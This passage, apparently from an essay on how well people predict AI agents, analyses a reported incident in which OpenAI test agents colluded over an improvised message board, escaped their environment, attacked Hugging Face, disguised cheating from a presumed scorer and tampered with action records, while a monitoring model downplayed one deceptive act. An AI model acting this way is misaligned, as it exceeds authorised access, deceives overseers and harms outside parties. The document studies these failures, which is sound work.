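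Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible.

### What the agents were looking for

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI's report also describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded otherwise, because the agents already had the answers. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task.

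The agents held back because they had read the research paper about ExploitGym. In their written reasoning, they concluded from it that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Much of their joint work therefore went into making a cheat look legitimate, and they hoped to find out from Hugging Face how the scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn about the scorer and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Most agents mentioned both motives. The investigators didn't check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Stronger evidence about the agents' motives is that an agent that can already produce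 the flag has little reason to steal it.

This time the agents held the false belief. They thought OpenAI would check how they got the flags, but it had not set up any such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out. An operator who knew exactly how OpenAI scored the test, and knew that the agents had the flags, would have predicted that they would submit them and stop. To foresee the attack, the operator would also have had to know about the agents' false belief.

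### Did OpenAI underestimate the agents?

The operators may have misjudged what the agents could do, what the test rewarded, or how secure the environment was. Any of these would be a failure to predict a plan in the sense used here. But the agents may also have known their limits and ignored them, which is a different problem.

OpenAI did underestimate the agents' abilities. It had designed its controls around its understanding of the threat at the time, and the agents got past them by finding flaws that nobody had known about. Some underestimation is hard to avoid in a test whose purpose is to find out how capable a model is. But OpenAI's staff had already seen a good deal of evidence:

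| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run, and advise that they don't need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload a shared internal service, and staff discover signs that someone has taken control of it |
| 7 July | After repairs, OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
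| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several warning signs. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. It is hard to say what "the person" believed when the person is a company, because some employees had the relevant facts but the people who needed them to make decisions did not.

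The restart on 7 July looks more like an inferential gap. By then, staff knew that agents in this test had taken over a service, and they had blocked the routes they knew about. They could have inferred that agents that had found one way out would look for another. But this is only a guess, because neither report records what anyone expected after the restart.

### What the test rewarded

OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. They hadn't meant to include impossible tasks, but it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable.

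The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Time may explain some of this difference. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work, and an agent with an easy task finishes early. Still, someone who knew that many tasks might be impossible and that the agents rarely gave up could have foreseen that some agents would try forbidden methods.

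The scoring was also misspecified. OpenAI wanted to measure skill at exploiting a particular flaw, but any agent that submitted the right flag would have passed. This is the same kind of mistake as asking for tea and getting the poor leaves. It didn't cause the attack, though, because the agents didn't know that the right flag alone was enough. The obvious repair would be a scorer that checks how each agent got its flag, but the agents already assumed they faced such a scorer and were trying to fool it.

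OpenAI's earlier training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the incident, it found that this kind of cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the attack, and that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate. OpenAI thinks the agents had generalised from exercises in which they were supposed to work together through an official tool.

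The developers' problem was more like the cliff-road rater's than the tea drinker's. To foresee these habits, they would have had to predict what a model would learn from thousands of rewards, including some they had given by mistake.

### A way out for an agent that can find it

OpenAI was also wrong about the agents' environment. It treated them as isolated, but they shared an internal service for installing software, which connected them to one another and eventually to the internet. Many of OpenAI's repairs are environment design. It is cutting connections to the outside and adding several independent barriers, so that one failure won't let an agent out.

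In the greenhouse, it was easy to separate a false belief about the robot from a fact about the room. That is much harder here, because an agent can escape through an undiscovered flaw only if it is able to discover the flaw. The same environment might have contained a weaker model. Whether OpenAI overestimated its barriers or underestimated its agents therefore depends partly on how we describe the case.

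### Limits that the agents recognised

Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often knew they were doing something their operators didn't want. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators looked at only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question, but no agent in those transcripts concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

This knowledge rarely stopped them. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. However, one agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to some data because it considered this social engineering.

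This incident differs from the other cases because the agents broke an explicit instruction to use only the intended flaw, whereas the washing robot did exactly what its owner said. A clearer explanation of the task would have told the agents little that they didn't know. OpenAI wrongly expected them to obey, and correcting that expectation would have helped OpenAI contain them but wouldn't have made them obey.

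A later OpenAI experiment complicates this. It measured how often a model attacked systems outside the task during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. Those instructions encourage it to stay within bounds. If they caused the drop, the operators had left out an instruction that the agents would mostly have followed, much as the tea drinker left out the leaves. But OpenAI changed the software at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions contributed.

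The incident fits the pattern only partly. OpenAI made all three kinds of mistake, and each made the attack easier. But Hugging Face would have been safe despite those mistakes if the agents had kept to the limits they recognised. It would also have been safe if the environment had really been sealed, even if the agents had ignored every limit.

The reports can't show how much each mistake contributed. OpenAI describes how it meant the test to work, which may differ from what its staff expected the agents to do. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine the safeguards, and their investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. They infer the agents' motives from what the agents wrote while reasoning, but that reasoning may not be the whole cause of what the agents did.

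### An investigator's own predictions

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra lists five ways she had badly misjudged the incident before she saw the data. She had imagined a few agents escaping separately, or one agent with several helpers. She thought reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled. She assumed the agents wanted the answers. She did not expect some agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the others, or to go to such lengths to tamper with the records of their actions.

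This is one person's recollection, but she evaluates AI systems for a living and got the motive wrong even though she already knew how the story ended. That kind of error can also make the next prediction wrong. Someone who thought the agents were looking for answers might expect them to leave Hugging Face alone once the company had removed every solution from its datasets, but agents looking for information about the scorer would have had a reason to keep going.

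### Judging a model by a few answers

A controlled study can compare people's expectations with what a model does, which nobody could do for OpenAI's staff. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise after seeing a language model get something right or wrong. They collected about 19,000 of these generalisations, covering 79 tasks from two standard collections of test questions.

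People generalised in consistent ways, so a program could learn to predict what they would conclude. But the language models' strengths didn't always match what people inferred. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

Suppose, for example, that a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so using a model is worthwhile only if it's right more than 90% of the time. People who see a weaker model struggle trust it only with simple sums, but when they see a stronger one solve a hard problem, they trust it with all their mathematics.

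| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions people give it | Simple sums | All mathematics |
| Right answers on those questions | 95% | 80% |
| Average points per question | 0.5 | −1 |

The stronger model may be better at every kind of question, including simple sums, but it does worse here because people give it questions they would never have given the weaker one.

The consistency may be the most useful finding for human-aware planning, because it suggests that a system could estimate part of a person's mental model from what that person has seen it do. But the participants judged only whether a model would answer correctly, and someone who can predict that may still have no idea what an agent will do when it can't find the answer. OpenAI's experiment with its customer software suggests how badly generalising from observed behaviour might fail. Anyone who had watched a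 model behave well with that software could have expected the same in ExploitGym.

### Reading the plan first

Agents that write down a plan before acting seem to avoid the problem, since the user can read the plan instead of predicting it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a test of this idea. In a simulation, 248 people used language-model agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much the user took part in each stage.

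The agents worked well when the plan was good and the user stepped in when needed while the agent carried it out. But people easily trusted plans that only looked plausible, so seeing a plan did not guarantee that they would catch its errors. Players in the search-and-rescue game could usually judge a robot's route, but they had a map to check it against. A user reading an agent's plan for a payment may have nothing comparable.

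Reviewing plans in advance probably wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. An agent's first plan would presumably have been to study the program and exploit the flaw, which is what OpenAI wanted. The attack developed over several days, as agents got stuck, found one another and shared what they had learned. Many joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help them, hoping to find something useful.

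A reviewer would have had to keep checking while the agents worked. OpenAI offers its customers a system in which a second model examines actions that need special permission and blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI applied this system to records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. This is encouraging, but OpenAI tested it only on runs it already knew had gone wrong. The report doesn't say how often the system would interrupt harmless work, and users who have to approve too many harmless actions may stop reading the requests.

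Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. People couldn't have checked them all alone, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, but GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy of the model replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents had approved it.
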